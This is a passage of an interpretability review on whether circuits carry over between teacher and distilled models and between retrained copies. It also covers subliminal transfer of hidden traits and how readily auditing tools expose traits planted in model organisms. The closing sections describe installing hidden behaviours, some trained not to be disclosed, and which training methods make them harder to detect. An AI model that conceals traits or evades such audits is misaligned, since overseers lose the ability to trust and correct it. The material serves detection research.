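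On the year task, the student kept 87.7% of the teacher's performance, measured by the probability given to later years. The teacher's main comparison head, head 1 in layer 9 (counting from 0), has nearly the same attention pattern as head 1 in the student's layer 4, with an average correlation of 0.945. Two early heads that encode the starting year also have similar causal effects in both models.

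Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that aggregate measures can hide the loss of a circuit. This is true of perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A perplexity about 50% higher doesn't show which abilities have gone. Average similarity between the models' activations didn't show this either. They measured it with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers' kernels on a scale from 0 to 1, and found an average of 0.92 when they paired layers by relative depth. But comparing the two models' answers on the name task would have revealed the failure at once, so this is not a case of matching outputs concealing a different mechanism.

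The year task comes closer to testing for such a case, because the student does most of what the teacher does there. The evidence suggests that part of the teacher's mechanism survives in a different layer. It isn't conclusive, since attention patterns in the name task had a correlation of 0.78 without any shared function. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they didn't verify the whole causal chain. They propose that circuits survive if they fit within the student's depth, but two circuits in one pair of small models are too few to establish this.

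### Fewer parts, each carrying more

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied how the same pair continues a series of numbers scattered through filler text, a task both models can do. They ablated components one at a time and measured how much the right answer's lead over a wrong one changed.

| Role of the head | Teacher: layer, head | Effect of ablation | Student: layer, head | Effect of ablation |
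|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | 4, 4 | −33% | 2, 4 | −88% |
| Moves them to the last position | 7, 11 | −42% | 3, 11 | −73% |
| Computes the next number | 9, 1 | −35% | 4, 1 | −78% |
| Detects repeated items | 1, 5 | −28% | none found | |

The student thus has counterparts for three of the four heads but relies on each much more than the teacher does. It also seems to have merged two of the teacher's MLP layers into one. Even the head that computes the next number changed somewhat. The teacher's version often promotes the last number in the series as well as the next one. The last number was among its top five tokens in 59% of examples, compared with 4% for the student's version.

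Finding a component in a student is some evidence that the teacher has a similar one, but it doesn't show how much the teacher needs it. In BERT and its student DistilBERT, the final MLP layers had very similar activations (a cosine similarity of 0.93), but ablating that layer cut performance by 77% in the teacher and only 5% in the student.

Across all components, the average loss from ablating one was 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT-2. For Llama 3.1 8B and a 4-billion-parameter student, it was 0.8% and 2.2%, although both models did well on the task. The students' losses are probably larger partly because each student has half as many layers, so each component does more of the computation. That would account for about a doubling, but the measured increases are larger. Haskins and Adams argue that such students may also perform worse on unusual inputs, which these experiments didn't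 test.

They also propose an alignment score to replace the slow manual comparison. It matches each teacher component to the most similar student component, then averages

similarity × (1 − difference in importance)

The GPT-2 pair scored 0.95 on the number task and 0.92 on the name task. But Haskins and Adams, too, found that the student prefers the wrong name in that second task. A high score is therefore not enough evidence that a working mechanism has carried over. It may be more useful for ranking several students of the same teacher, which is one of the uses Haskins and Adams recommend.

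### Did the head move, or did someone copy it?

Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe the comparison head as a mechanism that the student actively remapped into its shallower network. A simpler possibility is that the student inherited the head from the teacher layers it started with. They note that DistilGPT-2 was initialized from a selection of the teacher's layers. DistilGPT-2's model card, as reproduced by Microsoft Azure, describes a training procedure similar to DistilBERT's, and DistilBERT started from its teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, according to *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues, 2021).

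If DistilGPT-2 used the same selection, its layer 4 began as a copy of the teacher's layer 9, including head 1. The matches that Haskins and Adams found fit this. Teacher layers 4, 7 and 9 correspond to student layers 2, 3 and 4, and the head number is the same in all three cases, which would happen by chance only about once in 1,700 times. If this inference from the numbering is right, training on the teacher's outputs only had to preserve a useful head, which is much easier than recreating one.

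If the student started with layers copied from the teacher, that would also complicate the explanation based on depth. Copies of layers 7, 9 and 11 would have given the student three of the teacher's five name movers and two of the four heads that steer them. The student would then have started with much of the name circuit and still failed to keep it working. But copying can't explain why one of the two heads that encode the starting year is in layer 1 of both models, because the student's layer 1 would have begun as the teacher's layer 2.

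A direct test would be to distil the same six-layer student from random weights and look for the comparison head again. If the head reappeared, that would be much stronger evidence that imitating outputs can reproduce a mechanism.

### Training the student to match the circuit

If matching outputs leaves the mechanism open, researchers can add the mechanism to the training objective. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, do this for attention heads in Llama 3 models. They take a circuit that is already known in an 8-billion-parameter teacher and pair each relevant student head with the teacher head whose ablation has the most similar effect on accuracy. The student then minimises

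task loss + λ × Σ (1 − CKA of each pair)

so it has to give the teacher's answers and also represent the inputs similarly in the paired heads.

One task is to track which object is in which box. A student with 3 billion parameters scored 72% before training, 78% after ordinary distillation and 82% after circuit distillation, against the teacher's 85%. On questions about what characters in a story believe, circuit distillation had a smaller gain over ordinary distillation (65% against 63%). On both tasks, pairing heads at random left the student worse than it was before training, so the choice of pairs matters.

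Wadhwa and colleagues point out that better accuracy doesn't show that the mechanism transferred, so they examined the internals of a 1-billion-parameter student on the box task.

| | Before training | Trained on answers only | Circuit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA of paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Correlation between the causal importance of paired heads | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

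The rise in CKA is expected, because training directly optimized for it. The other two rows are better evidence, since training didn't target attention patterns or causal effects. The middle column shows that training on the teacher's answers alone made the student more accurate but barely made the paired heads more alike.

A correlation of 0.55 still leaves large differences. The pairing is crude, because two heads can matter equally for accuracy while computing different things. The method also requires the teacher's weights, a known circuit and a student that can already do the task to some extent. It could produce a small model that preserves a known mechanism, but it can't help researchers find one in a teacher they don't yet understand.

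### What shared starting weights pass on

A student can also pick up traits that nobody could find by reading its training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. Researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and train the student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then sometimes says cats. Cloud and colleagues found that this worked only when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

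Their explanation depends on shared starting weights. Suppose the teacher has moved a small distance d from weights that the student still has. Let J be the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights (rather than the inputs, as in earlier sections). The two models' outputs then differ by about J d, and one training step to close that gap moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJ d. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

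d · (JᵀJ d) = ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs the researchers use. With different starting weights, the gap in outputs no longer comes from d alone, and the argument fails.

The proof covers a single small training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small classifier with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned to match only the spare outputs, on images of pure noise. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed from each training step the small part that also improved digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs about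 as well as before. Two students can therefore imitate a teacher about equally well on the training data and still differ in what else they inherit from it.

Language models can pass on abilities this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student from the same base model became about 17 percentage points better at counting letters. A student from a different base model didn't improve. Earlier work described in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives some evidence about the mechanism. The teacher's prompt acted much like a fixed vector added to its activations, and the student learned a vector pointing in a similar direction.

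This seems to conflict with Stanton and colleagues' finding that starting a student from its teacher's initial weights didn't improve agreement between the two. But those initial weights were random, and the classifiers then trained for hundreds of passes through the data. In the language-model experiments, both models start from the same fully trained network and stay close to it, which is more like starting the student near the teacher's final weights.

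The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% when given none. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for three open models.

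A student can inherit traits from a teacher that has a different base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture of base language models, and found that none of these had to match for a trait to transfer. Sometimes a trait passed from one model to another but not the other way. A student used as a surrogate is still more likely to inherit hidden traits if it shares an origin with its teacher, but those traits may show up only under prompts like those used in training.

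## Do separately trained networks share circuits, attention heads and features?

Separately trained networks have at most a task, a dataset and an architecture in common, whereas a distilled student learns from its teacher's outputs and often starts with some of its weights. When researchers train the same small network again from a different random seed, they usually find the same general method built from different parts. Similarly, in language models, attention heads with a recognisable role tend to form in every retrained copy, but not always in the same layer.

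### Combining shuffles of five cards

The clearest tests use tiny networks and mathematical tasks, because researchers can try every input. Chughtai and colleagues, who distinguished strong from weak universality, trained networks to combine members of a mathematical group. Combining any two members of a group gives a member of the same group. The hours on a clock form a group under addition. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, and in that task the network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both.

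Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent each shuffle a by a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two shuffles. Each possible answer c then gets the score

score(c) = trace( ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹ )

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The right answer scores highest because the product is then the identity matrix. On a clock, the matrices are rotations, and the formula reduces to the cosine score for addition on a 113-hour clock.

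The card task allows six basic families of matrices, apart from a trivial one. The simplest represents a shuffle as 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Across 50 random seeds, networks most often learned this family and one family of 4×4 matrices, but some learned others, or more than two. They also learned that 4×4 family more often than another of the same size that performs better for the same total size of weights. So knowing the best solution wouldn't have been enough to predict which one a given network would learn.

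In the network the paper studies most closely, scores from two families explained 84.8% of the variation in the outputs, and removing the matrix products from the hidden layer ruined performance. Networks for seven groups and two architectures showed signs of the same algorithm. The paper therefore concludes that weak universality holds but strong universality doesn't.

### A second reading of the same networks

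In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the card experiment and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found neurons that sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move card 1 to place 5.

Suppose a neuron has to help determine whether two shuffles together move card 1 to place 5. This happens only if the second shuffle moves a card to place 5 from the place where the first shuffle put card 1. The neuron adds two numbers, one from each row of this table.

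| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves card 1 here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Second shuffle moves the card here to place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the first shuffle moves card 1 to place 2 and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 5, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron stays off. If the second shuffle instead moves the card in place 4 to place 5, the sum is 4 and the neuron is active, which rules out place 5 for card 1. Because ReLU sets negative sums to zero, the network needs other neurons with different values to detect the remaining cases. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of a card with a place, are enough to identify any shuffle.

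Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. Reversing the signs of both contributions left accuracy at 100%, since the sums still cancel, but reversing only one reduced it to 0%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a neuron respond to negative sums too, lowered the loss, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

They also explained why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. They proved that the number of relevant cosets an answer shares with the correct answer correlates with the trace in the matrix formula, so a network that only counts cosets would produce outputs much like those the matrix account predicts. Apart from the one-number family for even and odd shuffles, they found no sign that the networks multiply matrices.

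The coset account is the better supported of the two because of the interventions. Under both accounts, networks differ in which parts they learn, so the dispute is mainly about what the networks have in common. The dispute matters for surrogates because a mistaken interpretation of one network can seem to replicate in every other if researchers apply the same tests to each.

### Two ways to add on a clock

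Researchers have found two algorithms for addition on a clock that start from the same representation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a 59-hour clock. The number embeddings formed circles in both of the main networks they studied.

Adding 1 and 3 on a 12-hour clock shows how the Clock and Pizza algorithms differ. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 1 is at 30 degrees and 3 is at 90. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 120 degrees, which is 4. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle at 60 degrees, and then doubles that angle to get 120. The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 7 + 9 also equals 4 on this clock, but the midpoint of 7 and 9 is at 240 degrees. Doubling that gives 480, which is 120 after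 a full turn.

With w as the angle between neighbouring hours, the two algorithms give an answer c the scores

Clock: cos( w(a + b − c) )

Pizza: |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| × cos( w(a + b − c) )

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which makes the network less confident when the two numbers are far apart, as in these sums, which have the same answer.

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock score for 4 | Pizza score for 4 |
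|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 12 + 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 11 + 5 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two hours are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer scores zero. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a pair on opposite sides of one circle is usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular distances between the two numbers. With three circles it reached 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles was right every time, whatever the distance between the numbers.

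The two networks differed only in their attention. The Clock network had ordinary attention, which can multiply its inputs together, while the Pizza network's attention was fixed and uniform. As Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the learned algorithm switched sharply between Clock and Pizza. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once, and others used methods without circles.

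If one of these networks were a surrogate for the other, comparing their embeddings and answers would suggest a close match, but changing one input number slightly and watching the scores would reveal a difference. Zhong and colleagues compared how an answer's score responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The two responses were 99% similar in the Pizza network but only 33% similar in the Clock network.

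The Pizza account left a step unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP layer on every input to show that it doubles the angle, but did not work out how it does this.

### One strategy or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock, Pizza and coset circuits are all versions of one strategy based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Either remainder alone would allow several numbers.

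The theorem applies only when the clock's size has suitable factors, and 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore use a looser definition of a coset. A neuron's activation rises and falls like a cosine as the answer changes, so the neuron is active for a group of answers that are neighbours on its circle. Circles with different frequencies put different answers next to each other, so each circle narrows down the candidates in a different way, and together they identify the right answer.

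This explains why so few circles are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network uses m frequencies chosen at random on a clock with n hours, and

m > ( 2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ) ) / ( ln(π/δ) − 1 )

then, with probability at least ρ, the right answer's score beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own value. For a 113-hour clock, six frequencies give at least a 90% chance of a lead of more than 10%. Because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of n, much larger clocks need only a few more. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly this way across clocks of very different sizes. One exception was the simplest kind of network, with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which earlier work had found to use every available frequency.

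The theory gives good reason to think that networks that look quite different can share a strategy. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search algorithm that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue. But a more general description gives less information about any one network. The shared strategy covers both Clock and Pizza, so a researcher can't use it to predict whether removing all but one circle will make the errors depend on the distance between the two numbers. McCracken and colleagues also suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the strategy may extend to groups such as card shuffles.

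### In what respects can two language models match?

Nobody knows the full algorithm of a large language model, so researchers compare particular components. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. They found that a circuit's algorithm could stay the same while the attention heads that carried it out changed.

That result shows why it is too vague to ask whether two models have "the same circuit". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways components of two models can correspond.

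| Kind of correspondence | What the two models share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some component in each does the same job |
| Developmental | The components form at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They connect to other components in similar ways |
| Configurational | They occupy similar regions of weight or activation space |

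Trott regards a shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so it isn't a criterion. Induction heads are similar across models in several of the ways that matter. They occur in models of many sizes, form at similar points in training, tend to be at similar relative depths, and depend on heads that attend to the previous token.

Trott tested timing and position for those previous-token heads, using nine random seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each head, Trott measured the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it. In all the models, specialised previous-token heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves for the strongest head had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between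 sizes. The agreement on when the rise occurs is better evidence than these correlations, since any two curves that start flat, rise once and level off will correlate strongly.

The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and positions varied even more between models of different sizes. Larger models formed these heads slightly earlier, and their heads became more specialised. Trott examined only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions, so a shared function is likely but not established, even for these simple heads.

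The models' predictions move apart during the same period in which these heads form. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between Pythia models that differed only in their seed. Up to about step 256, the models became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context and diverged sharply, even though each was getting better at prediction. They then slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

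The average combines very different results for different words. The models' predictions converged well for common words and for function words such as "the", but the models disagreed more about rare words at the end of training than at the beginning. Arguments that a task forces networks into the same mechanism usually depend on the networks giving nearly the same answers, which these models don't do for rare words.

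### Which attention heads come back after retraining?

The largest study of retrained language models, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), compares attention heads one by one. Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained 26 configurations of GPT-style models with 2 to 12 layers, using 50 seeds for each of the smaller configurations and 5 for each 12-layer one.

To measure the stability of a head h, they record its attention pattern on each of 100 prompts. They do the same for every head in the same layer of a retrained model and calculate the cosine similarity between the patterns. They average the similarities over prompts, keep the best-matching head, and repeat this for every retrained model:

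stability(h) = average over retrained models of [ highest average similarity between h and any head in the same layer ]

Because each head is compared with its best match, the order of the heads doesn't matter. In an eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was generally near the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider than in shallower models. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so movement between layers doesn't explain most of the instability.

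Part of any stability score is automatic, because the first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, so a stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of a head's behaviour is the same. On a two-token prompt, a head that always attends to the first token and a head that makes each token attend to itself would have a similarity of 0.5, even though the second token attends to a different place in each. This effect shrinks as prompts get longer, which may partly explain why stability fell when Bali and colleagues lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute the fall to the greater variety of ways tokens can interact in a long prompt.

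The high scores in early layers also need careful interpretation. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the same layer resemble each other more in early and late layers than in middle layers, and a head with many near-duplicates is easy to match in another model. Even two well-matched heads could copy different information.

To test whether the unstable heads matter, Bali and colleagues ablated heads one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions got worse. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important. If this is right, the heads most worth explaining are the least likely to have a counterpart in a surrogate. But the correlations within individual layers were small and noisy, so this is weaker evidence than the dip in the middle layers.

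The similarity between two copies also depends on how they are trained. Layers whose heads had larger query weights (the weights that help decide where a head attends) tended to be less stable, so Bali and colleagues trained matching models with AdamW, a common training method that shrinks the weights slightly at each step (a form of weight decay). Stability rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP layers, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. This may be a reason to prefer a surrogate trained with weight decay over an equally good one trained without it, although the evidence comes from models with at most 124 million parameters.

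The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads that write to it. This fits the idea that different sets of heads can add up to similar representations. However, Bali and colleagues measured the stream with CKA, which ignores rotations, and the heads with cosine similarity, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A network can also have high CKA with another network and still lack one of its circuits, as DistilGPT-2 did.

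### When the surrogate is much smaller

Transfer is easiest when the surrogate is a retrained copy of the same model, but in practice the surrogate is often much smaller than the target. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that help Pythia models interpret ambiguous nouns. For example, "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", so a useful head should attend from "lamb" to the adjective that determines its meaning.

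In the model with 14 million parameters, one head in layer 3 gave 76% of its attention to the word that settled the noun's meaning. But when Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of", so it had apparently been attending to whatever came just before the noun. Another head in the same layer still picked out "friendly". Neither head picked out the word that settled the meaning when it was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", and mostly different heads responded to verbs.

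The model with 410 million parameters had several heads that attended to the informative word in all these cases. This could mean that larger models develop more general heads. It could also partly be a selection effect, since the larger model has 16 times as many heads to search for ones that pass.

Ablation also had different effects in the two models. Rivière and Trott measured performance by how well the distances between a word's embeddings in different sentences predicted people's judgements of whether its meanings were related. In the small model, ablating the selected heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the original performance than ablating other heads in the same layer. In the larger model, the difference was under one point on average and absent in its best layer. They suggest that other heads in the larger model can perform the same function.

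Some heads attend to informative words in both the small model and the larger one, so that finding transfers. But the larger model's heads are less narrow, and removing them does far less damage, than the small model would suggest. Distilled students also tend to depend more heavily on each component than their teachers do.

### The same concepts in different layers

Models from different companies differ in much more than their random seed. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two open coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as loops and import statements.

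For each concept, Wilam found the neurons that were active on every prompt in a varied set containing that concept, then removed any that were also active when the keyword appeared without its usual role, for example in a comment. If 1,000 neurons are active for real "for" loops and 900 of them are also active for the bare word "for", the remaining 100 give the concept a score of 0.1. Wilam calls these sets of neurons circuits, though the method identifies which neurons are active and not how they connect.

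The same concepts tended to have the most neurons of their own in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. In both models, Rust concepts also scored two to three times as high as Python ones. But the match was far from complete. In Qwen, simple Python keywords such as "import" and "break" had an average score of 0.31, against 0.09 for other control structures. In DeepSeek, the two groups were almost equal, at 0.14 and 0.15.

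The models differed much more in which layers carried the signal. The signal specific to a concept was clearest around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, in both programming languages. Wilam concludes that a list of concepts from one model is a useful guide to another, but that researchers must search again for the right layer before they probe or edit it.

The scores provide only limited evidence that the models share content. Wilam links a high score to a keyword that rarely appears outside its usual role. Two models could therefore rank concepts similarly because both reflect the same facts about Python, even if they compute nothing in the same way. Wilam also used the same activation threshold for both models, so differences in the typical size of their activations could explain part of the gap between layers.

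Comparing features extracted from two models is harder still, because each model's features are learned separately and have no built-in correspondence. Even transcoders trained on the same layer of the same model can share few features. Steering directions, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, raise a similar problem. The fortieth number in one model's residual stream has no particular relation to the fortieth in another's, so researchers must translate a direction before using it in another model. The stability of the residual stream suggests that a translation may often exist between retrained copies, but researchers can find out whether the translated direction has the same effect only by testing it in the target model.

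### What carried over

Separately trained networks shared the functions of attention heads more often than their locations. Previous-token heads formed at nearly the same time in every Pythia model that Trott examined, but a head's layer in one model was a poor predictor of its layer in another. Representations also carried over better than individual heads. Across retrained models, the residual stream remained similar but the middle-layer heads did not. However, networks with similar representations can still compute differently. The Clock and Pizza networks arrange numbers in the same kind of circle, but one network's mistakes don't predict the other's.

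## Do model organisms resemble models that acquire a trait in ordinary training?

Researchers can rarely compare a model organism with a natural case, because few models are known to have picked up a hidden trait by accident. They have instead compared organisms that acquired the same trait in different ways, and found that the training method strongly affects how easily interpretability tools expose it. Some findings about mechanism have been more consistent, because the internal direction involved existed in the model before researchers installed the trait.

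### How researchers install a trait

Researchers make most model organisms by fine-tuning a finished chat model, which means training it a little further on a small dataset. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They trained some copies on demonstrations, teaching them to produce the assistant's side of 3,000 conversations in which another model acted out the behaviour and of 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained others on synthetic documents, which were 40,000 texts about fictional tests in which an AI called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. These copies then behaved that way when told that they were PRISM-4.

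Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. To install a preference for Italian food, researchers might pair a preferred answer that recommends risotto with a rejected one that recommends a curry.

These methods usually add a separate training stage for the trait, which ordinary development wouldn't include. Szablewski and colleagues also tried working the trait into a model's normal training, which they call integrated training. The training data for OLMo 2, an open model, are public, so they altered part of the data for its regular DPO stage and reran that stage. This approximates what would have happened if the original data had favoured the trait.

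### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 organisms made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and the rest included models trained on bad medical advice and models trained to hide a secret word. The researchers ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the trait. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

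δ = average of (organism's activation − original model's activation)

at the middle layer. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles relevant prompts, δ would contain little information about the trait.

δ contained a lot of information about the fine-tuning data. When the researchers converted δ into the tokens it most resembled, 20% to 80% of the top 20 were relevant to that data, depending on the model and the type of organism. They also added δ to the organism's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, an organism trained to love cats wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

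GPT-5 was asked to work out what each organism had been fine-tuned for, as a test of how much these clues help. In some runs it was given the results from δ, and in others it could only question the models.

| What GPT-5 could use | Found the broad topic | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Results from δ, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Results from δ, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

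The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict them better by treating baking as more likely in all text. Minder and colleagues tested this on three models by replacing the organisms' activations along δ with the original model's. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, but the result for the third was unclear because replacing its activations along almost any direction harmed it.

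Fine-tuning on broad chat data left little or no readable trace, and training on a specialised field left a weaker trace than the narrow fine-tuning used to make model organisms. This is the most direct evidence that current organisms differ from models that have had only ordinary training. A tool that exposes an organism's trait may succeed only because narrow fine-tuning left a constant imprint on all of the organism's activations.

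### One trait, seven training methods

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters when the trait stays the same. They made 61 model organisms from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with about a billion parameters each, using three harmless traits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods. One was integrated DPO, and the other six were separate fine-tuning with DPO, demonstrations or synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

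A tool might find a trait more easily in one organism than in another just because the trait is stronger there. To control for this, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until organisms with the same trait showed it about equally often on 435 relevant prompts. The rates were roughly 30% for the cake facts (3% before training), 12% for Italian food (3% before) and 75% for submarines (15% to 21% before). On unrelated prompts, the organisms showed their traits only 0.14% of the time on average. The researchers excluded the submarine organisms trained on documents from the main results because a language model could often guess the trait in some of them just by reading ordinary answers.

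They then tried four tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens converts an activation from partway through the network directly into scores for next tokens, and the Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for how representations change in later layers. The fourth tool was steering with activation differences, as in Minder and colleagues' study. They left out sparse autoencoders, which gave too little signal.

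Even when organisms had the same trait at matched strength, the tools did far better on some than on others. For almost every trait and model, the oracle and steering had their lowest or second-lowest scores on organisms made with integrated training, although the logit lens did fairly well on the integrated Italian-food organism. No other ranking of training methods held across traits, tools and models.

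The researchers also distilled 96 students, some from the organisms and others from a model that had only been prompted to show the trait. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher, to avoid the subliminal learning that shared weights allow. These are the activation oracle's average success rates.

| How the organism acquired its trait | Oracle identified the trait |
|---|---|
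| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a teacher given separate DPO | 6.0% |
| Distilled from an integrated DPO teacher | 4.8% |

Distillation from a teacher given separate DPO produced organisms at least as hard to read as those from integrated training, and it used far fewer resources. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary organisms may be easy to read partly because their fine-tuning data have an unnatural style. A student sees the trait only in its teacher's normal answers, so it doesn't pick up that style. This explanation is plausible, but the organisms may also differ in behaviours that the matching didn't cover.

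Rewriting the submarine data with a different procedure produced organisms that showed the trait about as often but were generally harder to read. Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training methods gave the most readable organisms. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the gaps between methods. However, the researchers checked this only for the cake trait.

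Sheshadri and colleagues found that results depended on training in a similar way in a much larger model. They gave a language model acting as an investigator one of five tools for reading or changing the organism's activations. For organisms trained on documents and then lightly trained not to disclose their behaviour, the tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40% to 47%. For organisms trained on demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34%. They didn't match trait strength between the two kinds of organism, which may explain some of the difference.

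These results make it risky to generalise from an organism made in one way, since a tool's score may not carry over even to another organism with the same trait. They don't show that the hardest organisms are the most realistic. Integrated training looks more like ordinary development, but researchers still chose the trait and wrote the data for it, and the experiments changed only one stage of training. The tools also worked best when they could compare the organism with a version that lacked the trait. Developers often have no such version of a model they suspect of acquiring a trait naturally.

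### Does mixing in ordinary data make organisms more realistic?

If the traces come from training on too narrow a subject, adding ordinary data should weaken them. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding web text to a fixed set of 40,000 synthetic documents. One web passage for every ten documents noticeably weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average grade was no higher than the mark for identifying the broad topic. They recommended mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the trait.

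Szablewski and colleagues also used equal amounts but found no consistent benefit. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle on OLMo organisms, mixing made the trait clearly harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

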